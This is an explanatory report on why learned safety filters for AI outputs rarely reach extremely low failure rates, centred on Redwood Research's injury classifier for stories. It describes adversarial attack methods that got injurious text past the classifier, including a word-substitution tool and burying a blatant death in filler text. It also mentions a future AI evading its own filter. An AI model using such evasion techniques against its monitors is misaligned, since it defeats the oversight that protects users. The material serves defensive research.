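# Why learned classifiers and filters struggle to make failures extremely rare

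## What a filter must achieve for failures to be extremely rare

A learned filter is a program that checks an AI system's outputs and discards any that look unacceptable before they reach anyone. Developers build one by collecting examples of the system's output, paying people to label each as acceptable or bad, and training a second model to predict the labels. This often cuts the rate of bad outputs by a factor of a hundred or more. Reducing it to one in a million, or one in a billion, is much harder. Human labels contain mistakes, labelled data runs out, a strict filter discards good outputs along with bad ones, and very low failure rates take a lot of work to measure. The largest obstacle is that the outputs a filter checks in use differ from those in its training data.

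Suppose a cooking app uses a language model, the generator, to write recipes from the ingredients its users say they have. Nearly all of the recipes are fine, but occasionally one would make the cook ill, such as a stew that puts dried kidney beans straight into a slow cooker, which may never get hot enough to destroy their toxin. So the developers hire people who know about food safety to label tens of thousands of recipes. They use those labels to train a classifier, a model that reads a recipe and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. They also pick a threshold, perhaps 0.1. If a recipe scores above 0.1, the app discards it and requests another from the generator; otherwise the user gets it. The classifier, the threshold and the rule for handling rejected recipes together make up the filter.

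The food-safety experts could not read every recipe themselves. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual situation in its work on a filter for injuries in machine-written stories. A developer might pay people to look closely at a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not at hundreds of millions in deployment. The developer uses a classifier because human judgment is too expensive at that volume.

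### Four rates and how they combine

Four quantities describe how well the app's filter works:

- The base rate, π, is the share of the generator's outputs that are bad before filtering.
- The miss rate, β, is the share of bad items that the classifier accepts. Many papers call it the false negative rate.
- The false alarm rate, α, is the share of acceptable items that the classifier rejects, also known as the false positive rate.
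- The residual failure rate, r, is the share of bad outputs among those that pass the filter.

Users are exposed only to the residual failure rate. Developers usually measure a classifier's miss rate and false alarm rate, and have to calculate the residual rate from these.

Suppose the generator writes N recipes. Of these, πN are unsafe, and the classifier accepts a share β of them, so πβN unsafe recipes get through. The other (1−π)N recipes are safe, and the classifier accepts all but a share α of those, so (1−π)(1−α)N safe recipes get through as well. The residual failure rate is the number of unsafe recipes that pass divided by the number of all recipes that pass. N cancels, which leaves

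r = πβ / (πβ + (1−π)(1−α))

Most developers would be pleased with a base rate of 1%, a miss rate of 0.1% and a false alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, 10,000 out of a million recipes are unsafe, and the classifier misses 10 of them. It accepts 940,500 of the 990,000 safe ones. So r is 10 divided by 940,510, or about 1.06 in 100,000. The filter has made unsafe recipes more than 900 times rarer, but about 10,600 of every billion recipes that reach users are still unsafe.

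To bring r down to one in a billion with the same base rate and false alarm rate, the filter would need a miss rate of about 9.4 in a hundred million, or roughly one miss for every ten million unsafe recipes. That is about ten thousand times lower than the 0.1% in the example.

When misses are this rare, r is very nearly proportional to both π and β, so halving either one halves the residual rate. Developers can therefore reduce r by improving either the generator or the classifier. But the miss rate β is an average over the unsafe recipes this particular generator writes. If a better generator stops making blatant mistakes, the mistakes that remain may be the ones the classifier tends to accept, in which case β rises as π falls.

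If the false alarm rate α rises from 5% to 50% while β stays fixed, r nearly doubles, because the filter passes fewer safe recipes but just as many unsafe ones. Developers accept false alarms because lowering the threshold, which causes more of them, also reduces misses.

### Why one in a billion can be too many

Whether 10,600 failures in a billion outputs matters depends on how many outputs there are and how bad a failure is.

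For a large chatbot, a billion outputs is less than a day's traffic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.6 billion messages a day from consumer accounts in late June 2025. By July, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, or some 26 each. The user count has since risen to 1.2 billion a week, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If those users still send 26 messages each, they send about 31 billion a week, or 4.4 billion a day. The real number may well be higher, since people use ChatGPT more often over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Images add to this total, and an OpenAI product lead put them at 1.5 billion a week in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

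The table below uses the cooking app's 1% base rate and 5% false alarm rate, and assumes a service with 4 billion outputs a day. The base rate is an illustration, not an estimate for any real product.

| Miss rate | Residual failure rate | Failures per billion outputs | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 40 million |
| 1% | 1 in 9,400 | 106,000 | 425,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 94,000 | 10,600 | 42,500 |
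| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9.4 million | 106 | 425 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 940 million | 1 | 4 |

For many harms, the last row would be more than good enough. Few people would object to a chatbot that is rude to four people a day out of billions of exchanges. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that even a single failure can be catastrophic when the risks are high-stakes. It studied models that help users with dangerous chemical synthesis or take power-seeking actions, meaning steps to gain influence or resources.

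For harms like these, the relevant number is the chance of at least one failure across the whole deployment, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. If each of n outputs fails independently with probability r, that chance is 1 − (1−r)ⁿ. If r is one in a billion, the chance is 63% over a billion outputs and 98% over 4 billion. A developer who handles that many outputs a day with a failure rate of one in ten million will almost never have a day without a failure.

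### Average-case and worst-case performance

Most measures of a machine learning model average its performance over a typical mix of inputs, and a terrible mistake counts no more than a trivial one. The most common such measure for a classifier is accuracy, the share of items it classifies correctly.

Accuracy is nearly useless for judging whether a filter makes failures extremely rare. At a base rate of 1%, a classifier that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. The cooking app's filter is far better for users, but its false alarms mean it is right only about 95% of the time. If its developers cut the miss rate from 0.1% to one in ten million, failures would fall from 10,600 in a billion to one, while accuracy would rise only from 95.049% to 95.050%.

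Worst-case performance depends on whether any input makes the system fail badly, and how badly. This is a much stricter standard than average performance, and the two differ most clearly when someone is trying to cause a failure. If a filter fails on one in a billion ordinary requests, ordinary users will hardly ever see a failure. But that rate doesn't limit what a determined person can find, because that person doesn't send ordinary requests. If some phrasing gets an unsafe output past the filter, someone who finds it can use it repeatedly.

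Developers of high-stakes systems need both kinds of performance. Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes setting as one with an average-case measure of success at the intended task and a type of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment. For the cooking app, the average-case measure might be how much people like the recipes, and the catastrophic failure is a poisoning. Without the average-case measure, the problem would be trivial, because the app could prevent every poisoning by rejecting every recipe.

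### Counting in nines

Engineers often state reliability as a number of nines. A system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, and one that works 99.99% has four. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures. For a website, four nines of uptime allow about 53 minutes of outage a year.

A filter's "nines" can measure either the share of unsafe outputs it catches or the share of outputs reaching users that are safe. The cooking app's classifier has three nines on the first measure, since it catches 99.9% of unsafe recipes. The app has just under five nines on the second, because 99% of the generator's recipes were already safe. As a rule of thumb, the generator's two nines and the classifier's three add together. A claim of "five nines" for a filter can therefore describe an excellent classifier, or a mediocre one behind a generator that rarely produces unsafe output.

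The most ambitious target on record for a learned filter dates from 2021. *Redwood Research's current project* gives the aim as a model that never continues a story by describing someone getting injured, with little loss of quality. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had suggested the injury-filter project to Redwood and sat on its board, said the classifier would ideally have no misses. In practice the team wanted as many nines of reliability as it could get, and he had in mind something more like 10 to 30 nines than the four in 99.99%. He said this went far beyond what people in machine learning normally try for.

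Even a classifier that catches harmful outputs with ten nines of reliability, missing only one in 10 billion, would let a failure through about every eight months if the generator produced 4 billion outputs a day and 1% of them were harmful. For a 99% chance of a year without a failure, it would need a little over twelve nines. If one output in a million were harmful instead of one in a hundred, a little over eight nines would give the same chance.

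Thirty nines is harder to justify by volume, because no service will ever produce 10³⁰ outputs. Christiano also wanted enough nines that a system would probably never fail catastrophically, even over many times more examples than it had seen in training and even if its inputs changed in some unlucky way. The extra nines are a safety margin, but an unreliable one, because a filter's miss rate on one mix of inputs doesn't limit its miss rate on another.

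The target seemed worth pursuing for two reasons. First, Christiano accepted a fairly high false alarm rate. He argued that most inputs in practice are obviously safe, and that a system does little harm by being overcautious on the few that look risky. Second, the task is easy. Recognising that someone in a story has obviously been hurt takes no new knowledge about the world, so a capable model ought to manage it every time. In his view, models are unreliable in unusual cases because of the way they are usually trained.

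### Rare cases and new cases

Bad outputs get past a well-tested filter for two quite different reasons, and both Ziegler and colleagues and Jones and colleagues keep them apart.

Some failures belong to the same mix of cases that the developers trained and tested on, but are too rare to have turned up. Suppose that one unsafe recipe in a million is of a kind that the classifier always accepts. At a base rate of 1%, the generator writes such a recipe once in a hundred million tries, and a set of 100,000 labelled recipes has about one chance in a thousand of containing one. Yet that one kind of recipe keeps the miss rate at one in a million or worse, which is ten times too high for a residual rate of one in a billion. This can happen even when the sampling is sound, because the service is much larger than the test. Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to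 thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, and that anyone who plans for a million queries has to account for the one-in-a-million query.

Other failures appear only after distribution shift, which is any difference between the mix of inputs and outputs used in training or testing and the mix in deployment. The shift can come from new users, new kinds of request, a new version of the generator, or people trying to get past the filter.

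If the cooking app becomes popular with people who bottle their own vegetables, a type of unsafe recipe that used to be one in a million may become one in a hundred. The miss rate can then rise from one in a million to one in a hundred, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

In principle, more data helps with rare cases, because a developer who keeps drawing and labelling samples from the same mix will eventually find them, though this may be prohibitively expensive. More samples from that mix do not help with cases it never contained. A beta test, in which a limited group uses the product before release, narrows the gap by supplying real requests, but as Jones and colleagues point out, it cannot account for later changes.

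## One attempt from start to finish, an injury filter for stories

Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, began work on its injury filter in August 2021. The choice of injuries was arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues explain that the team wanted a failure that non-experts could recognise and a small model could detect, so that the team could push reliability to a level machine learning research rarely studies. The injuries represented things a powerful future system must never do, such as deceiving its developers.

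*Redwood Research's current project* planned to train a classifier and use it to discard text in which someone was injured. The team would then train a single generator to behave like the filtered one, which would avoid generating text only to discard it. All the published results come from the first step. The team's first goal was a filter good enough that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury. It planned to offer the public a bounty once it knew of no remaining failures, but it never reached that point.

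### The stories, the labels and the classifier

The generator reads three sentences of a story, called the prompt, and writes one more, called the completion. A completion counts as injurious if it describes or implies a new physical injury to a person or animal, or reveals that an existing injury is worse than it seemed. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death count too.

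The prompts came from a 300-gigabyte archive of fan fiction, which is amateur fiction about characters from existing books, films and games. For the generator, the team took GPT-Neo, a freely available language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained it further on only the first part of the archive in alphabetical order. That part turned out to be mostly about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* puts the number of Alex Rider stories at about 4,300. When prompted for the narrator's name, the generator answered "Alex" about 70% of the time.

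The team noticed the mistake early but kept the generator, because all the data labelled so far were its completions. Daniel Ziegler, the project's lead author, accepted in an interview with Filan (*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*) that the tests might therefore cover only a narrow range of injuries. He also thought a weaker generator might have made it easier for the filtered text to match the unfiltered text in quality.

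Only about 2.4% of completions to randomly chosen fan fiction prompts contained an injury, so a random sample the size of the training set would have included roughly 4,000. The researchers therefore searched for passages where an injury was likely, such as those where "sliced" appeared near a mention of a sword but not of bread. They replaced the next sentence of each passage with one from the generator and asked contractors whether the completion included an injury, with "Yes", "No" and "Unsure" as the possible answers. This produced 166,210 labelled training examples, about 10% of which contained an injury.

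The classifier was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. In training, the team counted "Unsure" as injurious and repeated injurious examples up to five times to offset the much larger number of harmless ones. In use, the system drew completions for each prompt until the classifier accepted one. If the classifier rejected 100, the system output nothing.

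### Three rounds of attacks

By 20 September 2021 the team had a classifier that rejected most injuries but still accepted some obvious ones. In one accepted completion, the narrator drops her baby while running. In another, someone fires a gun at a man, and the next sentence is "It had the effect that you'd expect."

The team used adversarial training, which means retraining a model on failures found by deliberate search. They collected these failures in three rounds, each with a different method.

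In the first round, contractors wrote prompts and completions by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit an example if they believed it was injurious and the score was below 0.05. Other contractors then labelled it independently. Ziegler and colleagues found that people could easily find injurious examples that the first classifier missed. But Surge AI, the data-labelling company that supplied many of the contractors, says its workers' first tricks, including euphemisms and double negatives, all failed. Those workers may have been attacking a later version of the classifier. The people who did best had backgrounds in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience.

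Handwritten examples were slow to produce, so in the second round the team used GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, to paraphrase them. They asked it to change names and details but keep the key events, discarded any paraphrase the classifier already rejected, and continued until they had five to ten paraphrases of each original. Contractors also labelled the paraphrases, since a paraphrase can easily leave out the injury.

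For the third round, the team built a tool to help contractors rewrite injurious passages. It highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score, and the contractor had to choose ones that kept the injury in the passage. Ziegler and colleagues recorded one session in which alternating between the tool's suggestions and manual edits lowered a passage's score from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes.

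| Source of training data | Examples | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Manual attacks | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

Fewer than half of the handwritten attacks received an injurious label, even though their writers had believed all of them to be injurious.

The contractors were allowed to write completions that the generator would almost never produce, partly because this made collection faster. The team also wanted to find every weakness in the classifier, including those that GPT-Neo would never expose. It thought a powerful AI system with bad aims might one day try to get around its own filter, and the system's past behaviour would then be a poor guide to what the filter had to catch.

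### How strict the filter could be

The team wanted a strict threshold that still kept the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. They measured the threshold's effect on quality in two ways.

During development, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the classifier accepts a share p of the generator's completions to some prompt. Filtering removes the rest and multiplies the probability of each accepted completion by 1/p, so the divergence for that prompt is ln(1/p). The team allowed an average of 0.5 because an early test with human raters had found no significant loss of quality at that level. If every prompt had the same acceptance rate, 0.5 would correspond to rejecting about 39% of completions. Acceptance rates are much lower for violent prompts than for peaceful ones,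 and this variation brings the overall share of rejections below 39%.

For the final four classifiers, this rule gave thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021. A completion had to score below about 0.2% to pass.

For the final experiment, the team drew between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered completions for each prompt, and raters chose the better of each pair. To estimate quality at a given threshold, the researchers counted how often the completions that scored below it, and so passed the filter, had won. This let them use the same ratings for every threshold. A win rate of 50% would mean the filter had not reduced quality. If no completion to a prompt passed, they counted that as a loss for the filter. They concluded that they could reject about a third of the generator's completions with a negligible effect on quality.

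The filter reduced quality surprisingly little for how strict it was, partly because of the task. A story can go in many directions, so the generator can nearly always find another acceptable sentence. Ziegler told Filan that he would not expect such a conservative filter to reduce quality so little on a task that requires steering towards a particular outcome. The mix of prompts also helped. Few random passages of fan fiction are fight scenes, as the team had noted in 2021, so the raters were mostly judging passages that were easy to filter.

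The filter's drawbacks were more visible in violent scenes. When Astral Codex Ten tried the system on a prompt about a nuclear bomb, with a looser threshold of 0.8%, the only passing completion it showed was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time. In the team's own quality test, the first classifier rejected every completion the generator wrote for some prompts, including one that ended "He died in my arms". It also rejected "I will have him", which describes no injury, after a passage in which a voice in the wind threatens revenge.

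### How often injuries got through

To measure the filter on ordinary text, the team drew 100,033 new snippets (a prompt with its completion) from its stories and generator, this time without selecting for injuries. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled any disagreement. The set contained 2,447 injurious completions.

The team ran four classifiers on it. They trained the baseline without attack data and added one more round of attacks to the training data for each successive classifier. The baseline missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries and rejected 25.5% of the harmless completions.

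These figures give the residual failure rate from the formula in the previous section. The base rate π is 2,447 out of 100,033, or 2.45%. The miss rate β is 2 out of 2,447, or 0.082%, and the false alarm rate α is 25.5%. So

r = (0.0245 × 0.00082) / (0.0245 × 0.00082 + 0.9755 × 0.745) ≈ 0.000028

The classifier accepted about 72,700 harmless completions and 2 injurious ones. About 0.003% of the accepted completions were injurious, compared with 2.4% before filtering.

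| Classifier | Misses among 2,447 | False alarm rate | Failures per 100,000 outputs, by the formula | Failures per 100,000 outputs, estimated by Ziegler and colleagues (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 2.8 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With manual attacks added | 3 | 27.0% | 4.2 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 2.8 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| With tool-assisted rewrites added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.7 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

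The team's estimates differ slightly from the formula's because they account for repeated attempts. The formula counts every accepted completion equally, but in use the system keeps generating completions for each prompt until the classifier accepts one. If the classifier accepts only a tenth of the completions to a violent prompt, that prompt has a one in ten chance of adding an accepted completion to the test, but a reader who supplies it will almost always get an output. The team corrected for this by giving such a prompt ten times the weight.

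As Ziegler explained to Filan, a prompt that leads to many injuries makes the system draw many completions, and each draw gives the classifier another chance to err. The simple formula will therefore tend to underestimate the failure rate if the classifier's misses are concentrated on violent prompts. Here the correction is small compared with the uncertainty from counting only two or three misses.

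The filter made injuries about 800 times rarer, which is impressive for a small model but far short of the original goal. Surge AI described that goal as a classifier with 99.999% reliability at catching violent text, and the baseline caught 99.92%. The whole system reached about four and a half nines, measured by the share of outputs free of injuries, while Paul Christiano had hoped for 10 to 30 nines. At four and a half nines, a billion completions would still include about 30,000 injuries, although the team judged only one of the four different snippets its classifiers missed to be clearly injurious.

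Nearly all of this reliability came from ordinary training and a strict threshold. The baseline did as well as the classifiers trained on thousands of attacks, within the large margin of error. The difference between two misses and three is too small to show whether a classifier has improved, so the team also compared all four at looser thresholds, where each made more mistakes, and again found no meaningful difference. The attack data did not make the classifiers worse on ordinary stories, even though it had replaced part of the ordinary training data and looked very different from it.

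### How hard the filter was to break

The researchers had hoped that adversarial training would at least make failures much harder to find on purpose. To test this, they had contractors attack the four classifiers over 14 days, in a random order for each person. Contractors had to bring the score below the filter's threshold of about 0.2%, which was harder than the 5% they had faced when collecting training data. The researchers measured the difficulty of finding failures by dividing the total time spent by the number of successful attacks.

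With the rewriting tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the baseline and 26 minutes to find one in the final classifier. In a smaller experiment without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes, an increase by a factor of 2.2 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5).

So adversarial training roughly doubled the work an attacker had to do. It also seems to have removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones, since most attacks designed for the earlier classifiers failed against the final one, while attacks designed for the final one worked nearly as well on its predecessors. The injuries that fooled the later classifiers also seemed somewhat less blatant to a researcher who rated samples of the attacks without knowing which classifier they targeted. The worst sampled attack on the baseline mentioned that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final classifier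 only implied that someone's father was dead.

But the doubling started from only 13 minutes, so a contractor with the tool could still get an injury past the strongest classifier in under half an hour. A person reading random outputs of the filtered system would have to read about 33,000 to find one injury.

An informal trial had suggested that the tool made contractors ten times faster, but in the timed experiments it made them less than twice as fast. Ziegler's team suspected that the tool helped much more with blatant injuries, which contractors rarely attempted because subtle ones were an easier way to get a low score.

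### The follow-up

After finishing these experiments, the team made two discoveries that changed its view of them. Ziegler, who posts on the Alignment Forum as dmz, described both in September 2022. The first, according to dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, was that the classifier had never really learned the attack data. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless. Yet 79% of the rewrites in the training set had injurious labels. (The 62% in the table above probably leaves out the "Unsure" answers, which counted as injurious in training.)

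This seems to conflict with the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, which found that each classifier missed very few injuries in held-out attacks of the kinds it had trained on. The results differ because the filter rejected anything that scored above about 0.2%, so an injurious rewrite with a score of 1% counted as caught, even though the classifier had in effect rated it 99% likely to be harmless. Training had raised the scores just enough to pass a very low threshold. In dmz's view, the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

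The second discovery was a blatant failure. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, used the rewriting tool to write a completion in which a man's eyes explode and "he died instantly". He surrounded the death with romantic and irrelevant text. The classifier gave the completion a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter. Thomas took about 40 minutes to find this failure.

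Thomas wrote much of this example himself, and GPT-Neo would be very unlikely to produce anything like it, so it doesn't affect the estimate of 0.003% for ordinary stories. But it weakens the earlier impression that the failures left after adversarial training were mostly subtle, because someone who set out to find a blatant one succeeded in less than an hour. The contractors had found subtle failures because those were the easiest way to meet their instructions.

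Quintin Pope, a reader of the post, wondered whether a better model would have detected the injury. He tried GPT-3, which missed the injury when he asked whether the text contained one, but detected it when he had the model work through the text sentence by sentence. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had built the example to fool a different model. He said the real test would be how long it took to find a new failure by attacking GPT-3 with the same tools.

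### The team's verdict

Redwood first presented the results in an upbeat blog post. In September 2022, dmz wrote that the post's tone was too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. The filter still failed on random samples, adversarial training had not made those failures measurably rarer, and blatant failures remained. The team added a note to the first post saying so. Ziegler had already told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

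Still, the team did not claim to have shown that adversarial training cannot produce extreme reliability, because it did not think it had done the training well. It had used a small model that sometimes misunderstood the story, collected mostly borderline attacks, and retrained the classifier only once while using its best attack tool. Any of these choices might explain the outcome.

So the project seems to support a narrower conclusion, dmz's warning not to expect robustness "easily", meaning while making many mistakes along the way. We can't tell from the experiment whether a larger model with better attack data would have cut the failure rate by a factor of ten, or even 100,000. But it does show that three rounds of attacks and nearly 19,000 extra examples can leave the failure rate on ordinary text unchanged.

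When a reader asked why the team was stopping rather than fixing these problems, Ziegler answered that the fixes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster on simpler tasks. The team moved on to tasks where a program could check the answers, such as deciding whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing one. Ziegler told Filan that if he returned to injuries, he would start by changing the definition, which was so broad that the classifier was being tested on cases people found ambiguous. He would have preferred to test it against a narrow set of unmistakable injuries and train it to reject a wider set as a safety margin.

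## Defining the failure and labelling examples of it

A classifier learns to predict the labels that raters give, which is not quite the same as detecting the failure. *Redwood Research’s current project* describes Redwood's classifier as predicting whether a human would say that someone got injured. The cooking app's classifier likewise predicts whether a food-safety rater would call a recipe unsafe. If raters consistently approve a dangerous recipe, a classifier that predicts their answers perfectly will approve it too.

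### Four causes of wrong labels

Some wrong labels are careless mistakes, as when a rater labelling her two-hundredth recipe of the day might miss the step that leaves raw chicken on the counter overnight. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) groups these mistakes with misunderstandings of the task. It notes that many safety datasets contain both a user's request and a model's response but only one label, so a rater who should judge the response may judge the whole exchange instead. Judging the wrong part can make many labels wrong. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), labels for the request alone matched one person's labels for the full exchange only 61% of the time, mostly because models had responded safely to malicious requests.

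Other wrong labels come from vague rules. If the only instruction is to reject anything "unsafe", one careful rater will reject a chocolate mousse made with raw eggs and another will accept it.

Raters can also disagree when they understand the rules and the facts equally well. Two experts may agree on how risky a rare burger is and still differ on whether an app should suggest one. Oesterling and colleagues point out that such disagreement is hard to separate from vagueness in the rules, because clarifying a rule often means choosing whose view of harm to follow.

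Finally, raters cannot see some harms. Cooked rice left out overnight can contain a bacterial toxin that survives frying. Raters who think frying makes the rice safe will all approve the recipe. Ziegler told Filan that this problem grows as tasks become more ambitious, since people want powerful AI systems to do things that people can't do themselves and may not know how to evaluate. Filan gave the example of a robot running Amazon. The company would have to reward the robot for decisions that raise long-run profit without being sure which decisions those are.

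Each cause of disagreement between raters needs a different remedy. Better training and checking of raters reduce slips, clearer rules reduce vagueness, and real disagreement requires a decision about whose views should count. Developers usually settle all three by majority vote, which hides the cause and can overrule a minority with a valid objection. Oesterling and colleagues try to identify the cause by fitting a simple model to each rater's past labels. They tag every text with concepts from a list of 483, such as "ammunition", and learn which concepts lead that rater to answer "unsafe". When the raters were language models, the fitted models predicted more than 80% of the labels correctly. Because the method learns from raters' answers, it can't reveal a harm that none of them noticed.

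### Skeletons, robots and vampires

Redwood's injury project shows how much work it takes to define even an easy concept. The team gave its contractors a core rule, to follow the most natural interpretation of the text, and a longer document on edge cases. Damage to skeletons and robots officially didn't count as injury, but the contractors still had to ask about vampires, who are undead but otherwise much like people, and the Terminator, who is a cyborg. At least one popular fictional world has fights between characters who seem to have no feelings but later turn out to have them, so whether such a fight counts as an injury depends on whether the rater knows the ending.

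Implied injuries were harder to label, because people differ on the most natural interpretation. Three of the four test snippets that at least one of Redwood's classifiers missed were of this kind. In one, a woman tells a man named Logan, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you." Ziegler and colleagues thought he had probably been hurt or ill, but he might have been drunk. In another, someone with a cut arm hears that a person may have to stay for a couple of nights, which might mean the wound is worse than it seemed. A third mentions someone's "past life", so somebody presumably died, and the team called this "technically injurious". The fourth snippet, which mentions a dead character named Alex, was clear.

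These rulings affect the results as much as the training did. The baseline classifier missed the examples about the dead Alex and the past life. The final classifier, after three rounds of attacks, missed the ones about Logan and the past life. The two classifiers tie under the official definition, but if only clear injuries count, the baseline has one miss and the final classifier has none. That difference is as large as any between the four classifiers in the official count, and both are inconclusive.

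More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. The team required contractors to match its answers on ten snippets and audited a sample of their later work.

### How often raters disagree

Pairs of Redwood's raters disagreed on the labels for 391 of the 100,033 test snippets from random stories, or 0.39%. They disagreed on 10.2% of the attacks written to fool the classifier.

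Like high accuracy, high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything is harmless. Two people who each flagged 2.4% of snippets at random would agree on 95% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people each judged whether 1,050 exchanges with language models were harmful. They agreed on 92.6% of them, with a κ of 0.66, but one person marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other marked 103. Their agreement was much lower on harmful exchanges, which are the ones a filter has to catch. These figures imply that both people marked the same 93 exchanges as harmful, little more than half of the 171 that at least one of them marked.

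Even experts disagree about which responses are failures. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, but qualified people evidently differ on what a good response to someone in crisis looks like.

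Disagreement can also depend on the raters' own experiences. *DisaBench* (2026) tested language models for harms to disabled people. Its four raters disagreed on the labels of 143 out of 525 responses, and κ averaged 0.31. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity, where κ was 0.09. When rating how harmful the prompts were, each rater gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own disability. People may overrate harms that affect them personally, or they may notice harms that others miss. In the second case, a majority vote would overrule the person best placed to judge.

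### What wrong labels do to training

Random errors do surprisingly little damage if there is enough data. Suppose a rater wrongly flags a safe recipe with probability f and overlooks an unsafe one with probability m, whatever the recipe. If recipes of some kind are unsafe with probability p, the rater will label them unsafe with probability

q = f + (1 − f − m)p

A classifier trained on these labels learns q instead of p. But as long as f and m add up to less than 1, q rises whenever p does, so riskier recipes still get higher scores. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proved that under errors of this kind, the best possible classifier differs from the best one for correct labels only in its threshold. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) points out that the best ranking of items stays the same. In one of Natarajan's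 experiments, on artificial data, methods designed for such errors were more than 88% accurate even though 40% of the labels were wrong.

This is one reason developers can use less careful labels in training. Redwood had just one person label each snippet for 89% of its training snippets, though it labelled its test data more carefully.

When failures are very rare, though, learning from imperfect labels can take an impractical amount of data. Suppose raters wrongly flag 0.1% of safe recipes and miss 10% of unsafe ones. One kind of recipe is never unsafe, and another is unsafe one time in 10,000. With perfect labels, 30,000 examples of the second kind would have a 95% chance of including one labelled unsafe. With these raters, the first kind gets about 1,000 "unsafe" labels per million and the second about 1,090. Distinguishing that difference from chance variation would take roughly a million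 labels of each kind.

A strict threshold causes a further difficulty, because raters make more mistakes on some items than on others. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) studied this kind of error in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. In the simplest case, an item's label is equally likely to be wrong whether the item is good or bad. With a threshold of 0.5, the best classifier for the faulty labels is then also the best for the correct ones. At any other threshold t, the matching threshold for faulty labels is t + e(1 − 2t), where e is the item's error rate, so it varies from item to item.

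The correction vanishes at a threshold of 0.5, but filters for rare failures use thresholds far below that. Suppose the cooking app wants to reject any recipe with more than a 0.2% chance of being unsafe. The threshold should be 0.0021 for plain recipes, where raters err once in 10,000 times, and about 0.012 for confusing ones, where they err once in 100 times. If the app used 0.0021 for both, it would reject every confusing recipe, including the perfectly safe ones. If it used 0.012, it would accept plain recipes with nearly six times the intended risk.

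Systematic errors are worse, because the classifier learns them as if they were true. If every rater approves the fried rice, then m is 1 for that kind of recipe, and its labels contain no sign of danger. More labels only make the classifier more confident that the rice is safe. Menon and colleagues have to exclude such cases from their proofs by assuming that every item's labels carry some information about the truth.

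*Paved with True Intents* (2026) gives some idea of how much relabelling helps. The researchers took prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset with safety labels, choosing borderline cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Their own raters changed 27.5% of the labels. Training on the new labels raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged, from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is modest for so many changed labels, though the new labels were open to dispute, since agreement between raters was only moderate (κ = 0.55). An average score also can't show whether the new labels corrected the consistent mistakes that matter most for rare failures.

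### What wrong labels do to testing

Labelling errors that barely affect training can make a test's results badly wrong. Suppose a filter accepts a million outputs, of which 10 are real failures, and raters wrongly flag 0.1% of the good ones. The raters will report about 1,000 false failures along with the real ones, and a developer who trusts that count will think the filter fails about 100 times more often than it does. OpenAI compares its search for rare conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

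Extra raters help a lot if their errors are independent. In the table, each rater is also assumed to overlook 10% of real failures. The last column adds a shared misconception that makes all the raters flag one good output in 10,000.

| Procedure | Labels needed | Real failures found, out of 10 | False reports | False reports with a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1,000,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
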